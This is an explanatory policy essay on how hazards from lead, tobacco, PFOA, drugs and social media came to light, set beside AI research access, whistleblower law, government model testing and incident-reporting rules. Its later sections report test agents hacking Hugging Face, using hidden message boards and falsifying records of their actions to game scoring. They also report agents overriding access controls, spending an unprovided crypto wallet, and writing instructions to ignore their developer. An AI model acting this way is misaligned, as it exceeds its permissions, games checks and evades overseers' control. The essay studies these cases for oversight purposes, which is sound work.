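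Meta has instead offered access to projects it chooses. In the first large project, which began in 2018, researchers waited almost two years for data that turned out to omit about half of Facebook's American users. The studies of the 2020 election, which included Allcott and colleagues' experiments, went much better. Meta said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that it could not restrict the findings. Michael Wagner, the project's outside observer, described the arrangement as "independence by permission". He called the work rigorous and ethical but said that Meta "set the agenda", according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

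Two details show what he meant. During the study, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which the researchers did not disclose when they published. Bak-Coleman and colleagues liken this to fitting air filters to a factory only while somebody measures its pollution. The standard of proof also varied. Leaving Facebook appeared to cut votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. If there was no real effect, the probability of such a result arising by chance was 1.5%. After a correction for the number of outcomes tested, that probability rose to 7.6%, and the researchers treated the result as not significant. Such corrections are good practice, but Meta's own staff had accepted any probability below 10% when they studied the benefits of Facebook for well-being.

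The project's latest paper, on untrustworthy content, appeared in 2026. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) notes that 12 of the paper's 30 authors were current or former Meta employees, and that the experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. Because the experiment changed so little, its small effect is weak evidence about a platform's total influence.

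### Article 40

The European Union has tried to give researchers a right to firms' data so that they no longer need an invitation from the firm. The right is in Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Researchers apply directly to the platform for data that anyone can see, such as public posts, and the platform must grant access without undue delay. University and non-profit researchers qualify if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure.

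The regulator in the country where a platform has its European base decides whether researchers get access to data that only the platform holds. For Meta, TikTok, X and Google, that country is Ireland. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, study a systemic risk in the EU, such as harm to minors, and publish their results free of charge. The regulator has 80 working days to decide. If it approves the application, it orders the platform to hand over the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, which it may do only if it doesn't have the data or if disclosure would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. The regulator also rules on that request.

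Under the European Commission's detailed rules, the data that researchers may request include the results of experiments on new features. In principle, a psychologist could therefore request the results of a future study like Project Mercury, but only if the company had run the study and the psychologist had some idea that it existed.

This procedure opened only on 29 October 2025. Given the time limits, the first orders could hardly have come before spring 2026, so any research based on them must still be at an early stage. The Commission began enforcement with public data, preliminarily finding in October 2025 that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome to access. That December it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act, partly for obstructing researchers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that even when a platform complies, outsiders cannot cross-check the data it sends.

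### What outsiders can study in AI

Released AI models are easier to study than social media feeds in one respect. Researchers can pay for access and ask a model the same question a thousand times, whereas each feed depends on one person's history. Anyone can also download some models and examine their internal workings. But developers can withdraw a closed model at any time. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut off Codex, a programming model used in about a hundred academic papers. It kept Codex available to researchers only after they complained. Developers can also suspend the accounts of people who probe their safeguards. In March 2024 hundreds of researchers signed an open letter asking for protection when they probe safeguards in good faith.

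Outsiders know much less about how people use these models, because the companies hold the conversations. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing unflattering figures, which Meta did not do with Mercury. But outsiders could not check how OpenAI had counted, or whether the conversations had helped or harmed these people.

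Researchers have found partial substitutes for company data, as they did with the Ad Observatory. The Allen Institute for AI offered people free use of ChatGPT in return for their conversations, and published about a million conversations in 2024. People who accept such an offer may avoid the subjects that matter most.

Outsiders have no substitute for company-granted access to unreleased systems, so "independence by permission" is the best they can get. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI work there because the companies invited them. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to help, but neither that law nor California's SB 53 gives researchers a right to request data. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act would apply to an AI company only if the Commission designated one of its services as a very large platform or search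 engine.

A similar right for AI would need stronger safeguards. People tell chatbots things they would never post, so a leak of conversations could do more damage than the Cambridge Analytica leak did. Researchers could work with many of these records on secure computers without taking copies away, as they already do with tax and medical data. They would learn even more if they could propose experiments for the company to run, but Article 40 does not require platforms to run such experiments either.

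## Who found the hazards, and how long it took

The public learned about Meta's research on teenagers from a departing employee, Frances Haugen, and then from lawsuits. Many earlier hazards came to light when doctors noticed an unusual injury, scientists outside the industry compared sick people with healthy ones, or a lawyer forced a company to hand over its files. For some hazards, a binding rule came within two or three years of the first warning to the company, but for the PFAS compound PFOA it took 63 years.

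### Eight hazards compared

This table shows the number of years from the private warning to the public evidence, and from that evidence to the rule. A private warning here is one that reached the company but not the public.

| Hazard | First private warning | First strong public evidence | First binding rule | Years | Main route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead additive, poisoning of workers | 1922 | 1924 | 1924, local bans on sales | 2, then 0 | Acute injury |
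| Leaded exhaust | 1922 | 1965 | 1973, EPA limit | 43, then 8 | A scientist from another field |
| Cigarettes, lung cancer | 1953 | 1950 | 1966, warning label | Evidence came first, then 16 | Outside doctors and statisticians |
| Nicotine addiction | 1963 | 1988 | 2009, FDA authority | 25, then 21 | Outside research, then leaked papers |
| PFOA | 1961 | 2011 | 2024, limit in drinking water | 50, then 13 | Court discovery |
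| Massengill's elixir | None known | 1937 | 1938, safety tests before sale | 1 from the evidence | Doctors |
| Thalidomide | 1959, nerve damage | 1961, birth defects | 1962, stricter drug law | 2, then 1 | Doctors |
| Social media, young people's mental health | 2019 | 2022, disputed | 2023, EU duty to assess risks | 3, then 1 | An insider and outside economists |

Several of these dates are debatable. Patterson's 1965 article was strong evidence that lead had spread everywhere, but Needleman's evidence of harm to ordinary schoolchildren came in 1979, six years after the EPA issued its rule. Bilott sent DuPont's documents to regulators in 2001, ten years before the epidemiologists began to report. Earlier EPA rules on PFAS covered only certain new uses. Choosing other reasonable dates would change some gaps by a decade or more, but the gaps for the elixir, thalidomide and the poisoned refinery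 workers would still be far shorter than those for leaded exhaust, nicotine and PFOA.

The hazards that were found quickly all had identifiable victims with striking injuries. Doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, alerted the American Medical Association to the elixir within weeks of it going on sale, because several patients who had taken it had died.

Thalidomide is a partial exception, since months passed between the mother taking the drug and the birth. Doctors made the connection because the injury was rare. Suppose a district has 1,000 births a year and a defect normally affects one baby in 100,000. The chance of two such births in a year is about 1 in 20,000, so a doctor who sees two has good reason to look for a cause. Suppose the same district normally has 300 heart attacks a year and a product raises that by 5%. The 15 extra cases would be very hard to notice, because chance alone typically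 moves the count by about 17.

Lung cancer took decades to develop, yet outsiders had strong evidence of its link to smoking three years before the earliest known document in which a tobacco company accepted that link. Smoking raised the risk so much that a study of a few hundred patients could detect the increase, and official death records already showed the epidemic. Social media doesn't fit the pattern well either. The harm is diffuse and scientists still argue about its size, but the EU required the largest platforms to assess risks to users' mental well-being four years after Instagram's survey. The EU could act quickly because it asked for much less proof than Kehoe had. The rule was also mild, and Facebook was 19 years old by then.

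Even sudden deaths can go unnoticed if nobody connects them. Workers had been dying at Dayton and at DuPont's works for a year before the Bayway deaths made headlines. People also respond mainly to the injuries they can see. Ethyl made its plants and filling stations safer after 1925, which prevented the kind of deaths that had alarmed the public, but cars went on spreading lead through the streets.

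The table is a small sample of eight cases, all hazards that somebody eventually found. It can't include undiscovered hazards, so the true delays for diffuse harm are probably longer. It also leaves out hazards that a company found and quietly fixed, which makes firms look worse than they are.

### What public money and public surveys added

No government laboratory discovered that leaded exhaust, cigarettes or PFOA was dangerous, but governments paid for much of the research done outside the companies. For example, Britain's Medical Research Council funded Doll and Hill's study, and the US National Institutes of Health supported Needleman's.

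The EPA's rule on leaded petrol also depended on government scientists. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, describe how they drafted it in their first years at the agency. The EPA's first proposal, in February 1972, relied on a formula that linked lead in the air to lead in the blood. The agency then published seven questions for scientists, including how dangerous settled lead dust was to children. The replies exposed weaknesses in the formula but brought new evidence about dust. The Centers for Disease Control, for instance, had studied people living near a lead smelter in El Paso, Texas, and linked lead in soil and household dust to lead in blood. The final rule of December 1973 drew on this broader evidence.

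Bridbord and Hanson thought Patterson was probably right but did not rely on his work, because it did not show how much lead in blood came from a given amount in petrol. They also feared that a successful attack on Patterson in court would bring down the rule.

Other government experts opposed them, so working for the government did not guarantee that a scientist would recognise the hazard. The federal health department said there was no firm evidence that lead from petrol harmed the general public. Some public health scientists also worried that a campaign against leaded petrol would divert attention and money from removing lead paint, which was causing the worst cases of poisoning.

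The best evidence came from a survey that began after the EPA had issued its rule. Between February 1976 and February 1980, mobile clinics from the second National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey visited 64 areas chosen to represent the United States. Staff examined people aged six months to 74 years and measured lead in the blood of almost 10,000 of them. They measured lead because Kathryn Mahaffey, an FDA scientist, had asked the organisers to include it.

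Over those four years, refiners roughly halved the amount of lead they used in petrol, and average blood lead fell closely in parallel, by about 37%. It fell among adults as well as children, and in all the main racial and regional groups. Lead paint could not easily explain the decline among adults, who rarely eat paint. Food makers were also reducing lead in cans, so petrol was not the only possible cause. But the survey made it very hard to believe the lead industry's claim that airborne lead was a negligible part of people's exposure.

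The survey also changed policy. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits on lead in petrol, but the EPA tightened them in 1982 and again in 1985. Bridbord and Hanson credit Joel Schwartz, an EPA analyst who used the survey data, with preventing the relaxation and producing the analysis behind the later removal of lead altogether.

Later surveys recorded a much larger fall. The share of American children aged one to five with at least 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell from nearly 80% in the late 1970s to under 5% in the early 1990s, according to Angrand, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*. They reviewed studies worldwide and found that average blood lead generally declined as countries removed lead from petrol. In Christchurch, New Zealand, however, average blood lead fell between 1978 and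 1984 while the lead content of petrol stayed the same, so other sources of lead must sometimes matter. They found no comparable series for Russia, Indonesia or the general population of Australia, one of the world's largest lead producers.

Researchers could study the effects of low lead levels only after the phase-out of leaded gasoline had begun. Before then, as Bridbord and Hanson point out, almost every American child had more than 10 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood, so researchers had almost no one with lower levels to compare them with. Social media researchers face a similar problem now that nearly all teenagers have smartphones.

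### Insiders and the law that protects them

Insiders seldom discovered a hazard before outside scientists did. More often they revealed what a company already knew, and these disclosures matter most when only the company has the evidence.

In May 1994 an anonymous sender mailed about 4,000 pages of Brown & Williamson's papers to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for the company, had copied them. They included the chief lawyer's 1963 memo about nicotine, which contradicted what the company's chief executive had told Congress a few weeks earlier.

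Jeffrey Wigand ran research at Brown & Williamson until the company dismissed him in 1993. In 1995 he told CBS's *60 Minutes* that the company manipulated the effect of nicotine in its cigarettes. CBS held the interview for months because its lawyers feared Brown & Williamson would sue the network for inducing Wigand to break a confidentiality agreement. Brown & Williamson sued Wigand, then dropped the case in 1997 as part of the industry's settlement talks with the states.

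AI companies have used contracts in the same way. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticise it or mention the promise. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that the clause should not have existed. The company released most former employees from the promise that month.

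In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, some of them anonymous, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar employees from criticizing them over risks, to set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against employees who went public if that channel failed.

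California's SB 53 has protected some of these employees since January 2026. A developer may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager, or use a contract to prevent such reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

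The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it leaves out contractors and most other staff. The danger they report must also be catastrophic, which the act defines as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. An employee who reports a smaller danger must rely on the act's other ground, a breach of its rules, or on California's general law, which protects people who report any illegal act.

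European Union whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They also protect contractors and former employees, but not people who report a danger that the Act permits. American securities law protects people who tell the Securities and Exchange Commission that a company misled investors, the route Haugen used. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley proposed a federal law that would protect people who warn about serious AI dangers even if the company has broken no law.

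Employees are already an important source of information about unreleased models, as in Mills's account. But outsiders learn only what worried employees enough to speak up, and may hear nothing about a hazard that no employee recognised.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking ability and had reduced their safeguards to find out how much they could do. It had meant to keep them off the internet and, in most cases, isolated from one another.

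Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to recognise an attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had found the intrusion through its own monitoring earlier that week. Staff could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack but not whose model the agents were using, and the company reported the attack to law enforcement. Staff first tried to analyse it with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. The team used a freely downloadable model instead.

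OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company's staff had seen warning signs for weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds the 27 June alert described in OpenAI's technical report. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* describes the contacts between OpenAI and Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
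|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents | On-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Agent activity caused an outage | Opened a security incident, repaired the system and resumed testing |
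| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the break-in |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | Contacted Hugging Face, unaware that its own agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led to an investigation | Began stopping the tests, and connected them to the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials |
| 21 July | | Told the public |

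Hugging Face found the damage to its own systems within days, which fits the historical pattern. The earlier signs had no obvious victim, and OpenAI took about eight weeks to understand them. The public evidence points more to a failure to connect warnings than to concealment like DuPont's. OpenAI disclosed the connection within a day of making it. However, in its first statement (OpenAI, 2026), it said that its security team had discovered the activity internally and did not mention the signs in May and June. OpenAI made those signs public in August and conceded that some could have led to an earlier response.

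OpenAI also invited two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, who spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had said in its July statement that the agents wanted the test's solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, so they could trick the scoring system. Better protection for the answers would therefore not have removed that motive.

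METR also found that agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records it evaluated contained small falsifications, apparently to test the method. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a shorter summary with the same title that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and were mostly trying to fool the scoring system. Even so, this is a new difficulty for anyone investigating a hazard, since the PFOA that Bilott investigated could not alter DuPont's files.

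OpenAI set the limits of METR's investigation, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the company's handling of the affair. METR therefore could not judge whether OpenAI should have acted sooner. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. METR reported that OpenAI set the start at 26 June, but almost all the records METR reviewed dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although METR reported no important redactions beyond those it described.

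METR wrote that it knew while drafting its report that it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this had affected some of its judgment calls. It stood by its conclusions, but an investigator who depends on being invited back has a reason to be gentle with the company, even without taking a fee.

METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. It wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Searching the training data could matter most, because OpenAI's own review found that the company had sometimes rewarded models in training for getting around restrictions, which may have taught them to do it again.

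One visible incident also brought others to light. Axios reports that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems in pre-release tests. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, a lawsuit by several advocacy groups, lists further cases from press reports, including access to an Australian government health database. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that it had been transparent and that every major laboratory faces the same problem. No court has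 ruled on these allegations.

### What government testers can see

Governments now have their own experts on AI hazards, whereas in 1922 the US Public Health Service had to ask General Motors whether leaded petrol was dangerous. But the first British, American and Japanese AI safety institutes had no regulatory powers, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024). Britain had committed about £100 million to its institute up to 2030, while the American institute had $10 million for 2024–25 and around a dozen staff. The paper notes a concern that the institutes' close relations with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality.

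Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 frontier systems since 2023, including their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. In one test, a model tries to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16. AISI cautioned that the simulated networks had no active defenders, so success did not mean that a model could defeat a well-protected company.

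The institute also tests what models do without permission, which is closer to the Hugging Face problem. In September 2026 AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI has also reported unauthorised behaviour by an agent during one of its own routine tests, and in October it described how it was making its testing environment more secure. Government testers can therefore find this kind of hazard themselves, but their tests carry some of the same risks as the companies' tests.

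The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. On 5 May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue on revised terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers may give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed (Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*). It can also test in classified environments (Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, 2026). That lets officials use secret knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks that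 a private evaluator would not have.

Both institutes depend on companies for most of this. A company decides whether to hand over a model before release, how early, and whether to include a version without filters. An institute can test a released model through the same service customers use, but then it may be measuring the filters rather than the model's abilities.

Models that anyone can download are an exception, since testers need nobody's permission. In 2025 these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models in AISI's hacking tests. The gap later narrowed, but AISI warned that open models might not match more recent advances, such as Mythos Preview, as quickly. A government can therefore often study a dangerous ability within a year of its first appearance, but by then other people can also download a model that has it.

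Models that companies keep for themselves are the biggest gap. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. A government test before release would not have covered that model unless OpenAI had offered it.

The blood-lead survey suggests a way to collect some evidence without a company's consent. Officials could measure lead in people's blood without access to Ethyl's laboratory, so Ethyl had no say in who took part or what the officials published. A government could similarly ask a random sample of hospitals, banks and schools each year to look for break-ins by AI agents. These surveys would miss attacks that nobody detected, and investigators might not be able to tell which company's model was responsible, just as Hugging Face could not. But they could show whether such attacks were becoming more common, which neither a test of a single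 model nor a company's own list of incidents can establish.

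## Duties to report harm after release

Governments can look for hazards themselves and also require companies to report any harm they learn about. Bommasani and colleagues list four choices that designers of such a reporting system must make: which events are reportable, what a report must contain, who must or may send one, and who may read it. The deadline for reporting and what the reader can do about a report also matter.

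### Drug reports

American doctors and patients may report a suspected side effect to the FDA or to the drug's maker, but they don't have to. The maker must pass the reports it receives on to the FDA, within 15 days if the reaction is serious and the drug's label does not mention it. It sends in other reactions in batches, every quarter for the first three years after approval and yearly after that.

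Most adverse drug reactions are never reported. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had compared official reports with cases found by more thorough searches. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, and it was still 85% for serious reactions. The share varied too much between studies to estimate the true number of reactions by simply scaling up the reports. In the middle half of the studies, it ranged from 82% to 98%, so 60 reports could represent anywhere from about 330 to 3,000 cases.

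Regulators partly get around this by comparing proportions. Suppose 20 of the 200 reports about a new drug (10%) describe liver failure, compared with 1% of the reports about all other drugs. This ratio of 10 is a strong reason to investigate. It stays the same even if doctors report only one reaction in twenty, as long as they underreport liver failure and other reactions equally. Like the reports themselves, the method works badly for common illnesses such as heart attacks.

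### Vioxx

The FDA approved Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller made by Merck, in May 1999. Merck had designed it to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs, and ran a trial called VIGOR to prove it, in which 8,076 patients took either Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck had the results by March 2000. Vioxx roughly halved serious stomach problems, but 20 patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 4 taking naproxen.

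No one in the trial took a placebo, so either Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck favoured the second explanation, but naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks to explain the whole difference, far more than aspirin prevents. When the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the trial in November 2000, the article included only 17 of the 20 heart attacks among the Vioxx patients. The other three happened after the cut-off date for heart problems, which was a month earlier than the one for stomach problems. The journal criticised the omission in 2005.

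The FDA, however, had the full count of heart attacks and discussed it with outside advisers in February 2001. It lacked the power to order a new warning or a new trial, so it had to negotiate with Merck over the label. Vioxx's label did not describe the heart attacks until April 2002.

Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial testing whether it prevented growths in the bowel. In that trial, 46 of the 1,287 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of the 1,299 on placebo. Peter Jüni and colleagues then pooled the older trials and concluded that the danger had been evident since the end of 2000, which Merck disputed. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. This figure is approximate because they calculated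 it by applying the risks seen in trials to the number of prescriptions.

The regulator therefore knew about the heart attacks for most of the time Vioxx was on sale. A faster report from Merck would have saved a few months at most. A placebo-controlled trial of heart risk, started in 2000, might have saved years, but nobody could make Merck run one.

Congress responded with the FDA Amendments Act of 2007. The FDA can now order a company to study a drug's risks after approval and to change its label, with fines for refusing. The act also required the agency to rely less on doctors' reports and to search insurance and hospital records itself, covering 100 million people by 2012. Unlike doctors' reports, these records show how many people took a drug and did not fall ill.

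The 2007 act also required companies and universities to publish the results of most drug trials on a government website, usually within a year of the trial ending, but compliance has been poor. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre examined 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019 and found that 41% had results published on time and 64% had results published at all. Companies complied more often than universities, so much of the failure was probably neglect rather than concealment. The FDA sent its first formal notice of non-compliance in April 2021, more than thirteen years after Congress passed the law.

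### Substantial risks and a partial amnesty

DuPont and 3M should have reported the risks of PFAS under Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act. The section requires a company to tell the EPA immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk. The EPA first interpreted "immediately" as within 15 working days, and since 2003 has interpreted it as within 30 calendar days. The company decides whether its information meets the test.

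By 1991 the EPA suspected that companies had been keeping reportable studies in their files, so it offered lower penalties to companies that agreed to search their records and hand over whatever they should have reported. A company that signed up would pay $15,000 for each late study of effects on people and $6,000 for each late study of any other kind, up to $1 million in total. The ordinary penalty was up to $25,000 a day, so a single study that was a year late could in theory cost a company about $9 million.

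About 120 companies signed up and sent in more than 10,000 studies and reports, far more than the EPA had received since the duty began in 1977. The companies paid a little over $20 million in total, or roughly $2,000 a study.

The number is strong evidence that companies had widely ignored the duty, but not that they had hidden 10,000 dangers. A company reached the $1 million cap at its 167th animal study and owed nothing more for any study after that, so its lawyers had good reason to send anything doubtful. The EPA's instructions had also been vague. The agency left reports of contaminated air, soil and water out of the main audit because its own guidance on them was unclear.

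The deal also failed to bring in some of the most important evidence. In 1981 DuPont had found PFOA in the blood of a worker's baby, showing that the chemical could cross the placenta. The EPA learned of this in 2001, from Robert Bilott. To settle claims over this and other failures to report, DuPont agreed in 2005 to pay $10.25 million in penalties and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The settlement was a record for the EPA at the time, but a tiny fraction of a year's income from products made with PFOA.

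Simple arithmetic explains much of this behaviour. Suppose reporting a hazard will cost a company *R* in lost sales and reputation, the penalty for silence is *F*, and the chance of being caught is *p*. A company that cares only about money reports when *R* is less than *p* × *F*. The amnesty made *R* smaller and more predictable while leaving *F* large for companies that stayed out. For a product as profitable as Teflon, *R* was still too big. After an amnesty, companies that expect another one also have less reason to report on time.

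Reports also achieve little if nobody can read them. In 2021 The Intercept revealed that the EPA had received at least 1,240 reports of substantial risk since the start of 2019 and had published only one. Some of the agency's scientists had trouble finding the others. The EPA blamed a lack of staff and money, and resumed publishing the reports in 2022.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

In 1986, two years after the Bhopal disaster, Congress required larger factories to report each year how many pounds of each listed chemical they had released. The resulting register, the Toxics Release Inventory, made these releases public but did not limit them.

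James Hamilton found that the companies in the register lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out in June 1989. Later research found that the companies with the largest losses cut their reported emissions the most. Total reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999.

Part of the reported fall may not be real. Factories can estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a change in estimation method can look like a reduction. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from EPA air monitors and found that the readings did not always show the large drops companies reported. They also used a statistical check for invented numbers. In many natural sets of figures, the first digit is *d* with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30% of figures start with 1 and under 5% start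 with 9. The monitors' readings fitted this pattern, but the companies' figures for lead and nitric acid did not.

Stricter air pollution law after 1990 also accounts for some of the real reductions. The register probably made companies cut pollution, though by less than the headline figure. Anyone could check that figure against readings from the EPA's monitors, which measured the same air, but AI regulators have no equivalent.

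### The rules for AI incidents

California and the European Union now require AI developers to report certain incidents, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. Developers in California report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature allowed the office to share reports with the governor, legislators, the federal government and other state agencies, but exempted the reports from public records requests. Legislators may receive versions with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). The public will get a yearly summary, with the first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

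New York set a shorter deadline. Amendments signed in March aligned some of the RAISE Act's main definitions with California's but kept other differences (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The state's Department of Financial Services may also write detailed rules under the act, which could let New York adjust the duty without a new law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The penalties in the table come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

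The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines in days.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| What triggers a report | Death or injury from loss of control of a model, or from theft of or tampering with it; catastrophic harm; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Safety incidents, under definitions close to California's | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
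| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Under the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

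For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the European maximum fine of 3% of turnover is $1.5 billion. If a report would cost that company $20 million in lost business, an American fine of $1 million would not make reporting worthwhile even if the company were certain to be caught. With the European maximum, a 2% chance of being caught would be enough to make reporting worthwhile. Companies also worry about their reputation and about lawsuits, and the European Commission may never impose a fine near the maximum, but the American fines alone give a large developer little reason to report.

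The federal government may also override the two state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, according to the National Law Review. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. The bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

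Whether such a law would resemble the weak cigarette label of 1965 depends on what federal duty replaced the state ones. Both states have prepared for a federal system. The law firm Davis Polk notes that New York's regulator may accept federal reporting rules in place of its own, and California's may do the same.

### OpenAI's 19 cases

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its models had misbehaved, on a page it set up after its agents broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the cases happened in May or June but that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

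Four of the cases were added that week. All four dated from June, and OpenAI had learned of three of them only in August or September. In one, an agent got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The agent repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. A second AI model, which graded the agent's work, did not consistently object. In another case, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and spent money from it, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

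Earlier cases looked more like deception. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes an unreleased model that wrote instructions into its summaries of its own work, including some to ignore messages from its developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. During training, models in another family tried to hide mistakes and invented missing historical data.

California's law would probably not have required a report on any of these cases. None caused deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage. The model that generated instructions to itself to ignore its developer comes closest to qualifying, but the law requires a report only if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. As under section 8(e), the company is the first to judge whether those conditions are met.

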